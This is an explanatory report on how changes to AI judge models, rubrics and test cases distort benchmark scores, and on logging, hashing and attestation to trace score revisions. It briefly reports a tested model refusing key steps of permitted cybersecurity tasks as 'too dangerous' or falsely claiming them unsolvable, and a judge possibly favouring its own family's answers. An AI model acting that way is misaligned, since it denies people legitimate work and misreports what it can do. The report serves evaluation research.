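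Readers of a benchmark usually care most about whether a new judge changes how the tested models rank. Ayyagari ranked ten models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and again with Sonnet 4.6. About five of the 45 pairs of models switched order. Two runs of the same Sonnet version reversed about two pairs on average, so the new version had a real but moderate effect.

Switching to another company's judge had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered about 13 of the 45 pairs differently. Gemini was also the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above one of the Qwen models, which may mean it favoured its own answers. But Ayyagari had cut off some long answers at a fixed length, and the judges may just have treated the unfinished answers differently.

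Zhang and Yang also found that switching to another model family was at least as disruptive as updating within the same family. Such switches replaced 40–77% of the proposals in the top 30%. The choice of judge also changed how the tested models ranked on Omni-MATH-2, a revised mathematics benchmark, so the problem isn't limited to matters of taste such as writing quality.

A more capable judge may not be more accurate at a given task. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested replacement judges on four sets of paired answers. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, replacing a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters with one that had 4 billion clearly improved accuracy. Moving to larger Qwen3 models or updating hosted MiniMax models did not improve accuracy as reliably.

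That study measured accuracy, which might not reveal the kind of failure Zhang and Yang found in Mistral. A judge can pick the better of two answers when it has to choose, but give both the same score when it grades them separately. Whether a replacement is safe therefore depends partly on how the benchmark uses the judge.

### Edits to the rubric

A judge can also change when someone edits its rubric, the written instructions on what to reward and penalise. Yagubyan compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions and two judges. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, since two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt can produce different majorities on a close question.

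The results for Mistral-Small 3.2 are stronger evidence that wording matters. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased its instructions, the share of proposals in the small set that got the most common score fell from 90% to 65%. The same paraphrase had little effect on the spread of the old version's scores, and changing the temperature had almost no effect on the new version's. The new version's clustering of scores therefore came from the combination of model and prompt, and an owner who tested only the paraphrased prompt would have underestimated it.

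In Sunkavalli's study, when a paraphrased rubric replaced the original, about one in 18 pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking from harshest to most lenient on the Portuguese essays, compared with more than one in five on the English essays. Asking for a single overall score instead of five separate ones moved some judges by up to 0.79 standard deviations.

Research on rubric-induced drift found that rubric edits meant to keep the standard the same could cut a judge's accuracy in the target domain by up to 27.9%. That is the worst case, not a typical one, but it shows why the judge model's name and version aren't enough to identify the grader.

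### What a few version pairs can show

Newer judges are not always harsher than the ones they replace. Zhang and Yang tested five replacements, including a switch from a smaller to a larger DeepSeek model, and Sunkavalli tested another five. On average, the new judge was more lenient in five of these ten cases and stricter in four. The direction was unclear in the remaining case, Gemma.

Zhang and Yang's three main pairs of judges are too few to estimate how often a replacement goes badly wrong. One pair lost its resolution, and even if the three were a random sample of all updates, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Narrowing that range requires many more pairs. Scoring thousands more proposals with the same six judges would measure each shift more precisely but would hardly narrow the range.

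The pairs aren't a random sample either. The researchers chose models that were available, and several came from the same family, so their results may be related. All the judges in Sunkavalli's study ran on Amazon's hosting platform, and a change in the surrounding software could have contributed to the shifts. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through.

Even a well-measured shift may apply to only one kind of work. Zhang and Yang gave their three main pairs of judges 48 pieces of code to review. Qwen's clear shift towards leniency nearly vanished on this task. Mistral's new version was much more lenient, but it used a range of scores and could still distinguish sound code from faulty code.

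## How can a changed judge be told apart from a changed system?

Suppose a company has a judge model grade its chatbot's answers every week. The score stays at 80% for months and then rises to 84%. The chatbot may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient. Judge drift is a change over time in how a judge scores the same material. It can happen without notice if another company hosts the judge.

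Suppose that 80% of the chatbot's answers are good, both before and after the rise. The old judge accepts 95% of good answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of bad ones (its specificity). Out of every 100 answers, it passes 76 of the 80 good ones and 4 of the 20 bad ones, so the score is 80%. The new judge also accepts 95% of good answers but rejects only 60% of bad ones. It passes 76 good answers and 8 bad ones, so the score is 84%. With the old judge, a score of 84% would have meant that the chatbot had improved and about 85% of its answers were good.

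### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people have graded some of the same answers as the judge, the company can estimate both error rates and work backwards. The reported rate is

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀).

- p is the share of answers that the judge passes.
- θ is the share that really are good.
- q₁ is the judge's sensitivity.
- q₀ is its specificity.

The first part counts the good answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts the bad ones that it lets through. Solving for θ gives

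θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

For the old judge, this is (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%. For the new one, it is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55, which is also 80%. The old judge's raw score was right only because the four answers it wrongly passed happened to cancel out the four it wrongly failed. For a chatbot with 60% good answers, the old judge would have reported 65%.

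The formula dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. It assumes the human labels are right and the judge has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the new ones. The judge must also do better than chance, or the denominator is zero or negative. The labelled set doesn't need the same share of good answers as the new data, so a company can collect labels once and reuse them.

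The corrected score is imprecise when there are few labels. Suppose people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad answers, and the judge grades 1,000 new ones. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected score a 95% margin of about 6 points either way for the old judge and 8 for the new one. Both margins are larger than the four-point rise the company wants to explain. If people graded 200 of the new answers themselves instead, the margin would be about 5.5 points.

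Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the whole interval to less than 10 points. But the corrected score in that example is zero, so the formula cuts off the lower half of the interval. They also tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than a score computed directly from the same number of human labels. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

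The same 200 labels are much better for detecting a change in the judge. The old judge would reject about 80 of the 100 bad answers and the new one about 60, a difference of more than three standard errors. A company may therefore know that its judge has changed long before it can say exactly what the chatbot's score should be.

The correction can also make a comparison between two models less accurate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the correction with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points.

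The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity and specificity added to 1.09 for Gemma, compared with 1.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by that sum minus one, so a small mismatch in the error rates becomes a large error in the result. Separate labels for each model, combined with a different correction method, restored the right order but put Gemma about 15 points ahead. Fiedler advises checking the judge's error rates for each tested model before using shared ones.

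### An alarm for the judge

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to tell the two kinds of change apart while a system is running. At intervals, the judge regrades an anchor set, a fixed set of examples with human scores. The answers in these examples are old, so a change in the chatbot can't affect them. If the judge's scores on them move by more than chance, the judge must have changed.

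At regular intervals, the monitor picks an anchor at random and sends it to the current judge. It then computes the gap

g = (y − h + 1) / 2,

where y is the judge's score and h the human score, both between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.5 means that they agree. The monitor compares each gap with a baseline, the average gap for the original judge over the whole anchor set. If the original judge scored 0.06 above people on average, the baseline is 0.53. If its successor is 0.10 stricter, the average gap falls to 0.48.

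The monitor then places a small imaginary bet that the judge has become stricter. It starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ × (baseline − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before it sees the next score. A second bet, with the sign reversed, covers a more lenient judge. If λ is 1 and the gap is 0.05 below the baseline, the evidence grows by 5%. Real gaps vary from one anchor to the next, so the evidence goes up and down.

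If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, as in a fair game of chance. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, a player who starts such a game with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. One rubric has two bets, one in each direction, so the chance that either ever reaches 40 by luck is at most 5%. For R rubrics and an error limit of α, the threshold is 2R/α.

Suppose the judge changes and the evidence grows by 5% per anchor. It reaches 38.8 after 75 anchors and 40.8 after 76, which triggers the alarm. If the monitor sends one anchor for every five ordinary items, the alarm comes after 380 ordinary items.

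The 5% limit covers the whole life of the monitor, so a team can check the evidence after every anchor. An ordinary significance test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, so 27 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 75% of the time. When Li repeated a test on a moving window of recent anchors, which is the usual method, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

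### System or judge

A second betting process tests whether the chatbot's ordinary scores have fallen. To save money, a cheap judge grades every answer and the main judge grades only a sample. A stricter judge can also set off the alarm for a system change, sometimes before the anchors have supplied enough evidence that the judge changed. The monitor therefore waits for a set number of items, called the guard window, before it attributes a fall to the system.

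| System alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Earlier, or within the guard window | Judge |
| Yes | Never, or after the guard window | System |

If the judge and the chatbot both change, the verdict is still "judge". Li reasons that nobody should trust the system alarm until someone has checked the new judge against the anchors. But a real fault in the chatbot can then go unnoticed for longer.

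Li tested the monitor on streams of 1,200 items drawn from HelpSteer2, a public set of chatbot answers with human ratings, and introduced each change after item 300. The monitor had 200 anchors and graded one for every five items. In one test Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The monitor detected the change in all 60 streams, typically about 500 items after it was introduced.

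Two of those 60 alarms probably came before the change, since another table in the paper gives 97% for the same test, apparently because it leaves out such early alarms. The 60 streams all contain the same version change, so they are weak evidence of how often the monitor would catch other ones. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it caught this change in 50 of 60 streams. It never attributed the change to the system, but the system alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have set it off.

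In a harder test, Li made the judge stricter by telling the same model to give top marks only to flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The monitor's verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 streams with a guard window of 300 items, and in 91 with a window of 50. In half of these streams the chatbot had also become worse, and Li still counts "judge" as correct there. On the summaries, the monitor got all 120 streams right, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 240.

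The anchors have to raise an alarm quickly enough. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 large judge changes to the system. With 200 anchors and a check every five items, it made no such mistakes, but it detected only 41 of 60 real faults in the chatbot.

The full arrangement cost roughly two-thirds as much as having the main judge grade every item. A version that cost about a fifth as much as full grading missed most of the chatbot's faults. At Li's prices, the 240 anchor checks in one stream cost about 37 cents, so the human labels are likely to be the larger expense.

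### How many anchors are enough

Smaller shifts require more anchors to detect. Sunkavalli compared old and new judges on the same 20 essays and detected four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, a 19-point shift on a 1,000-point scale, would have required about 100 essays.

Anchor essays also helped to correct the scores. A school could have mistaken the 133-point fall under Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a decline in its students' writing. Sunkavalli calibrated the judges on anchor essays, which reduced the apparent decline to 0.1 points. In the worst case examined, calibration reduced the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%.

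Li's monitor can miss a change of judge because it checks only the average gap for each rubric. A new judge like Gemma 4, which was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, could leave that average almost unchanged, so the evidence of a change wouldn't grow.

### An audit before the switch

A company can look for such changes before it replaces its judge. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls, in which the old and new judges grade the same anchors more than once. Their 48 anchors were 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals. The audit has three checks, done in a fixed order because a later result means little if an earlier check has failed.

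| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution: can the new judge still tell items apart? | More than half the scores are identical, or the sound and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use the new judge |
| Order: does it rank the items as before? | The two judges' rankings agree less than either judge's own rankings do when it grades twice | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
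| Origin: has the whole scale moved? | The judges disagree on pass or fail for more than 10% of items | Convert the old scores with a formula fitted to the anchors |

The order check is stricter than Zhang and Yang's own conclusions suggest. All four pairs of judges for which they report the comparison fail the check on the anchors. For the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the rank correlation between the two judges was 0.85, lower than each judge's correlation with its own repeat runs (0.89 and 0.92). According to the table, this pair needs rescoring, but Zhang and Yang prescribe calibration.

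Zhang and Yang seem to have left the second check untested on new judges because they fixed only two thresholds beforehand, one for resolution and one for pass-or-fail disagreement. In both tests, on the GPT pair and on two DeepSeek models, the new judge could still tell items apart, but its scale had moved. These results confirm the first and third checks. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their earlier data, so they describe them as a proposal.

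About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked properly, provided the set included both sound and flawed items. When Zhang and Yang picked eight anchors at random, 62% of the sets were too one-sided for the resolution check. They also found that the count of identical scores is a better warning than the distance between sound and flawed items. In repeated samples of the anchors, the distance measure flagged the failed Mistral judge only about half the time, even though that judge gave nearly every proposal the same score.

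### When the anchors mislead

Anchors may not resemble the material that the judge usually grades. For the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.73 on the wider pool, and the disagreement on pass or fail was 12.5% on the anchors but 32.7% on the pool. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift. A result close to a threshold therefore needs a larger check on ordinary items.

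Wrong human labels affect the correction and the monitor differently. If 10 of the 100 answers labelled "bad" are really good, the lenient judge in the first example would accept about 9.5 of those and 36 of the other 90. Its specificity would then appear to be 54.5% instead of 60%, and the corrected score would be 77.8% instead of 80%.

Li's monitor is much less sensitive to mistakes in the human labels. It compares the current gap between the judge's score and the human label with what it was at the start. Because the same label is used both times, it cancels out on average, even if it is wrong. Labels still matter for deciding which judge is better, and they go out of date if the company changes what it counts as a good answer. People then need to grade the anchors again.

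A judge may also have seen the anchors before. Zhang and Yang asked their judges to identify proposals and checked the titles they gave. The new Qwen model recognised 29% of the proposals and the old one 12%. The gap between the two judges' scores was 0.155 standard deviations larger for recognised proposals. These proposals were also older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause.

Keeping anchors private makes a judge less likely to be trained on them, but every check with a hosted judge sends the anchors to the provider. A company can reserve some anchors for occasional use. If the judge's scores change on the regularly used anchors but not on the reserved ones, the regularly used ones may have leaked.

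### New cases for an unchanged judge

The score could also have risen from 80% to 84% because the chatbot's bad answers became more convincing, while the judge's behaviour and the chatbot's true quality stayed the same. If the old judge now rejects 60% of bad answers instead of 80%, the score rises to 84%, as it did with the lenient successor. Old anchors can't reveal this change because they contain only the old kind of bad answer.

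Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied a similar problem with chatbot conversations from online shopping. People had rated the conversations from 1 to 5, and a judge's scores were meant to match those ratings. Software periodically used the ratings to rewrite the judge's prompt. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of conversations. They call the resulting loss of agreement "judge drift", although the judge would still have scored the old conversations as before.

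In one set of streams, a tuned prompt's typical error rose from 0.38 points just before the change to 0.67 just after, although the model and the prompt stayed the same. The tuned prompt went from 54% better than the original prompt to 8% worse. These figures imply that the original prompt's error fell from about 0.8 to 0.6, so the new conversations were not harder for every judge. The tuned prompt had probably become too specialised.

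With further tuning, all twelve methods again beat the original prompt by the end of the streams, though most had not regained their full lead. Retuning as soon as recent errors grew gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on a fixed schedule. But each new prompt also changes the judge. Kleinkop and colleagues also supplied a human rating for every conversation immediately, and a company with that many ratings would hardly need a judge.

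Li's monitor has no verdict for a change in the cases. If the new cases lowered the scores, the anchors would show no change and the verdict would be "system", even if the chatbot was as good as ever. To find out whether the chatbot got worse, people also have to grade a new random sample of recent answers.

| What has changed | Judge's scores on old anchors | Judge's error rates on fresh answers | Human scores for fresh answers |
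|---|---|---|---|
| The system's quality | Same | Same | Different |
| The judge | Different | Usually different | Same |
| The kind of cases or answers | Same | Different | Same or different |

### Pinned and hosted judges

A company can rule out many changes to its judge by pinning an open-weight model, which means keeping one downloaded copy together with its prompt and software. It can run that copy on the anchors again years later. But it has to pay for the hardware and can't use the strongest closed models as judges.

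A pinned judge can still become less suitable as the systems it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick which of two answers to a mathematics problem was correct. Judges trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate on stronger models' answers, for all three base models and all three training methods. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved every judge, so the old training data was part of the problem, though stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. These judges were finetuned for the task, and the results may differ for a general-purpose model used as a judge.

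When a provider gives a hosted judge a dated version name, it is promising that the version won't change, but users can't fully check this. Zhang and Yang note that the provider may still change how it runs the model. They also couldn't fix the sampling settings for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because the service rejected those settings. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

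Chauvin and colleagues developed a way to detect such changes without human labels. It uses short inputs for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied, so the output varies even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the model can break the tie. If the mix of outputs later changes, the model or the way it runs has probably changed. They tried the method on 131 hosted services and found suitable inputs for most of them.

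Some providers also reveal the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that these probabilities are enough to detect a single step of further training. Both methods are more sensitive than an anchor set, but they can't show whether the change affects any scores, so they work best as an early warning to rerun the anchor set.

A judge can't be retested after its provider withdraws it. Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start of the study, partway through and at the end. At a later check, Claude Sonnet 4 could not score any of them because its provider had classed it as a legacy model and the service refused the requests. The study therefore has Sonnet 4's scores for the Portuguese essays but not for the English ones.

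Fiedler points out that a new judge can grade the existing human-labelled set without any new human work. But the new judge can be compared with a withdrawn one only if someone saved the old judge's scores for the same items. It is safest to run both judges on the anchors while both are still available. A company that relies on a hosted judge can save that judge's scores for the full anchor set on the first day of use.

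## What must a log record so that a changed score can be traced?

A saved score is of little use unless the log records which grader produced it, whether anyone has changed it since, and what it was before. UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, stores much of this automatically.

Inspect writes a log file for each benchmark task it runs, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the contents. For each item (a "sample" in Inspect), the log has the question, the reference answer, the conversation, the scores and a list of events. The log also records the model and its settings, the graders, the installed software packages and the saved version of the source code. A "dirty" flag means the code folder contained unsaved changes, so the version number doesn't fully identify the code that ran.

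The log also includes the task's version. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains how Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made benchmarks, numbers its versions. In a version such as 3-A, the number changes when old and new results may no longer be comparable, and the letter changes when only the interface has changed.

### Rescoring a finished log

Anyone who rescores a log in Inspect can add the new scores to the old ones (append mode) or replace them (overwrite mode), and can write the result to a new file with "-scored" in its name or overwrite the original file. UK AISI made the safer option the default for both choices.

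| | New file (default) | Same file |
|---|---|---|
| Append (default) | Both sets of scores in the new file; original untouched | Both sets of scores in one file |
| Overwrite | New scores in the new file; old scores only in the original | Old scores gone |

Only the last combination destroys the old scores immediately. Replacing the scores in a new file is also risky, because the old ones survive only as long as someone keeps the original file, and a reader who receives only the new file can't see them.

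None of the options UK AISI lists for the rescoring command records who ran it or why. An evaluator can add this information afterwards with a separate function that edits a log's tags and notes and records an author, a time and a reason for each edit.

### One edited score

Suppose a faulty grader gave an answer 0.40 when it deserved 0.95. In the example that UK AISI provides, a user called "anthony" enters 0.95 and gives a bug in the model grader as the reason. The edit then goes through five steps:

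1. Anthony loads the log and selects the sample and the score.
2. Inspect makes 0.95 the current value and adds it to the score's history with the author, time and reason. The 0.40 stays there as the first entry.
3. Inspect adds a separate event to the sample's record, which readers can see in the log viewer.
4. Inspect recomputes the overall results. In a log of ten samples, the mean rises by 0.055.
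5. Anthony saves the log. Until then, the change exists only in the computer's memory.

Someone editing many scores can postpone the fourth step until the end. If they forget it, the log will have corrected item scores and an outdated average. They can also leave the reason blank, in which case the log records the change but not the reason for it.

### Excluding or zeroing a sample

Sometimes there is no correct value to enter, for example because a server crashed partway through a task. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect describes two commands for such cases. The "exclude" command replaces the score with NaN ("not a number"), which Inspect leaves out of the average. The "zero" command replaces it with the score of a program that does nothing. The evaluator first runs that program on the same sample, and its score can be above zero if the task gives some credit for doing nothing.

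Suppose a model gets six of ten items right and three wrong, and the tenth crashes. Excluding the tenth gives 6/9, or 66.7%, while scoring it as zero gives 6/10, or 60%. Excluding it is fair if the crash had nothing to do with the model, but zero is the better choice if the model caused the crash.

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* makes a similar distinction for automatic grading. If the tested model replies in the wrong format, the answer counts as incorrect and stays in the denominator. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, the sample is left unscored and removed from the denominator. Frequent unreadable verdicts can therefore change a score even if every readable verdict is correct. Inspect reports the number of unscored samples, but the count can miss some. If a model attempts an item twice and only one attempt has a readable verdict, Inspect by default uses that verdict alone and counts the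 item as scored.

Both commands keep the earlier score in the history, but they rewrite the log file in place. If someone later retries a sample that ended in an error, the new result replaces the sample's earlier exclusion or score of zero.

Inspect can also mark a sample as invalid, so that it runs again in the next batch. The function that adds the mark has fields for an author and a reason, but the function that removes it has neither.

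### Why the file alone is weak evidence

The author's name in an Inspect log is just text. For exclusions, it defaults to the user's name in Git (the version-control software) or on the computer, and anyone can type a different one. UK AISI warns that "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". A person with write access can change a score from 0.40 to 0.95 and delete the old value from the history, or replace the whole file.

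Files in online storage can usually be overwritten too, so keeping logs there doesn't solve this by itself. On Amazon's storage service, Inspect can refuse to save a log that somebody else has changed since the editor opened it. This prevents editors from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but the check is optional, so a dishonest editor can skip it.

The logging software can also have faults. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), developers fixed three relevant ones in the last week of October 2026. A logged message could change when an agent later edited it, some agent commands could bypass transcript recording, and a field cleared by an edit could read back as if it were unchanged. If a log records the logging software's version, readers can check whether such a fault might have affected the log.

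### A chain of three entries

Readers can detect a changed file with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any length. The same contents always give the same hash, changing one digit gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows a hash chain for the benchmark from the first section, whose score rose from 75% to 80% without any new answers. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.

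| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First score: 150 of 200 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Answer key corrected: 156 of 200 | 7c1e | a94f |
| 3 | Five items removed: 156 of 195 | a94f | 02d8 |

If someone changes the first score to 154 to make the correction look smaller, the hash of entry 1 becomes e350. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so the chain breaks between them. The forger can put e350 into entry 2, but this changes the hash of entry 2 and breaks the link to entry 3.

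*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working prototype of this kind. Its first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash, and its checking program reports the position of the first mismatch. *Hard to Fool* (2026) uses a chain in a system where an AI model proposes financial research ideas and ordinary code tests them. If anyone edits, removes or reorders an event, the research campaign halts.

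But a forger can recompute every hash after the altered entry, which takes very little time. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage investments, acknowledges that its chain can't detect this. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3.

### A copy that someone else holds

The forger's recomputed chain ends in a different hash. If an outsider recorded the hash 02d8 when entry 3 was added, they can see the chain has changed. The outsider doesn't need to read or store the log, since one hash covers every entry up to that point. But the forger can still rewrite anything added after the last hash an outsider recorded, undetected, so the log's owner has to send out new hashes regularly.

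*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of how language models turn theories into code, used several outside parties. A timestamping authority signed the time at which the researchers sealed their plan. The random assignments depended on a number that the US standards agency NIST published later, so the researchers couldn't have chosen convenient assignments in advance. Readers can check these steps without the researchers' help.

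A record created by another party is better still. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an AI agent's request signs a receipt for it and submits the receipt to a transparency log, a public list that allows additions but no changes. A company that hosts a judge model could sign the model's verdicts the same way. The published speed tests used a simulated log on one laptop, so they don't include the delay of a real public log.

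### Finding one entry among a million

Checking an old entry in a hash chain requires every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the program hashes each one, then combines the first two hashes into one new hash and the last two into another. It then combines those two new hashes into a single root hash.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the owner supplies the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The reader hashes entry 3, combines that hash with the hash of entry 4, combines the result with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and checks that the final hash matches the published root.

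Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The reader doesn't see the other entries, which is useful if they contain private questions. As with a chain, someone other than the log's owner must hold the root, or the owner could build a new tree.

Crosby and Wallach described efficient data structures for tamper-evident logs in 2009. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifying transcripts of chatbot conversations, cites their work.

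### Attested evaluations

A matching hash shows that a result hasn't changed, but not that it came from the named model and answer key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a developer's self-reported evaluation results provide "very little confidence" on their own. A trusted execution environment can supply better evidence. This is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about exactly what software is running there.

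*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) connects a benchmark score to its inputs by running the test in a sealed hardware environment. The developer sends in an encrypted model, the auditor sends in encrypted test code and questions, and neither sees the other's files. After the test, the hardware signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the system publishes the statement in a transparency log.

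The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU. Running on an ordinary processor without protection cost $2.61. The paper's text gives a factor of 21.7, but that matches the unprotected processor's cost relative to the GPU. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model on a GPU.

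Newer hardware has removed most of that slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 GPUs reduced throughput by 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a loss of 1–3% on the later B200, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, ran those tests. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still calls it impractical to run whole pipelines for large models this way, because of limited memory and slower performance. The GPU measurements weaken the argument about speed, but memory could still be a problem for the largest models.

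Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such systems. They suggest running the same audit on hardware from different manufacturers. Their design outputs only one overall result, so an auditor who wants to trace a revision would need to change the test code to output item scores or at least a hash of them.

Attestation can cover the judge too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a funding agency publish hashes of its approved model, rubric, prompt and software before it grades any applications. An independent verifier would then check that the sealed grading environment contained exactly those components. The agency couldn't quietly change the rubric after seeing who had applied, but it could still approve a bad rubric at the start.

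### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, similar to a hash. It computes a short proof along with each answer, and anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint. The guarantee depends on cryptography, so users don't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

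Producing the proof is the slow part. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that it takes about 13 minutes for one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens of text. A newer system proves 86 tokens a minute for a model with only 270 million parameters, and checking its proofs takes a few seconds. At that speed, proving 500 judge verdicts of 1,000 tokens each would take about four days, and a model that small would probably be a poor judge.

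The time required may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a speed of 53 tokens a second, taken from a company's blog post, for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, the same 500 verdicts would take about 2.6 hours. They caution that the figures in their comparison come from different hardware and security levels.

These systems usually convert a model's numbers into a simpler format before generating a proof, so the proof applies to the converted model. Because rounding differences can change a judge's close verdicts, a benchmark's owner would need to use the converted model for the official scores too.

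### False entries and missing runs

Hashes and attestation cannot guarantee that a logged score is correct. If an evaluator types 150 when the model got 140 items right, a hash chain will preserve the 150. Attestation can rule out that kind of typing error, but it will still certify a score based on a wrong answer key.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a project with sound records but an unreliable measurement. The researchers used language models as observers and logged every request to them before and after sending it. They hashed all their files and followed a plan fixed in advance. The records had no defects, but the measurement failed its reliability test in both planned studies.

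A log also can't show runs that nobody entered in it. An evaluator can test a model five times and log only the best run, and the chain of records will have no break. Routine cleanup can remove evidence too. According to UK AISI, a cleanup option for batches of evaluations now deletes more of the logs left by interrupted attempts.

Logging a request before sending it means that a crashed or abandoned attempt still leaves an entry. *Hard to Fool* goes further by recording every trial and crash. For studies whose data don't exist yet, it also locks the code that will decide the result and allows only one verdict. But a researcher can still copy the software and experiment privately first.

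Outside records can reveal some of these missing runs. Inspect logs the identifier of each request to several large providers, and a provider's list of requests could show some that are absent from the log. This works only if the provider cooperates and the evaluator used the same account for all the runs, and it doesn't work for a model on the evaluator's own computer.

### Reading the transcripts

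Intact transcripts also need checking, because a score can be misleading even if nobody has tampered with it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check transcripts with the help of AI. The paper comes from UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and four other organisations. Its steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is a program or AI model that searches transcripts for a pattern, so an AI scanner is a kind of judge.

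The team ran 40 cybersecurity tasks ten times each, and one model scored unexpectedly low. The pass-or-fail results didn't show why. When the researchers read some transcripts, they found that the model had refused to carry out key steps, often calling them too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only some of the refusals, so the team built an AI scanner with four categories of refusal.

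The scanner agreed with human labels on 99% of 400 samples, though a researcher on the team had written the labels. Reviewing the results also showed that the definitions didn't cover models that gave up on a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so the team expanded the category of indirect refusals to include this. The log must identify which version of the instructions the scanner used, just as it must identify the version of a judge's rubric. Dubois and colleagues also recommend validating the scanner again whenever its model changes.

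Besides scores, a useful log contains the prompts, replies, tool calls, tool outputs and errors, along with times, token counts and settings. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, error messages exposed a folder called "benchmark", which revealed to the tested model that it was being evaluated. Researchers discovered this only later, and they could not have found it in a log that omitted tool outputs.

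Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis. This made sense for studying refusals, but an evaluator who does it before computing a score needs to keep a list of the removed runs. Otherwise nobody can check whether a model's failures were more likely to be removed.

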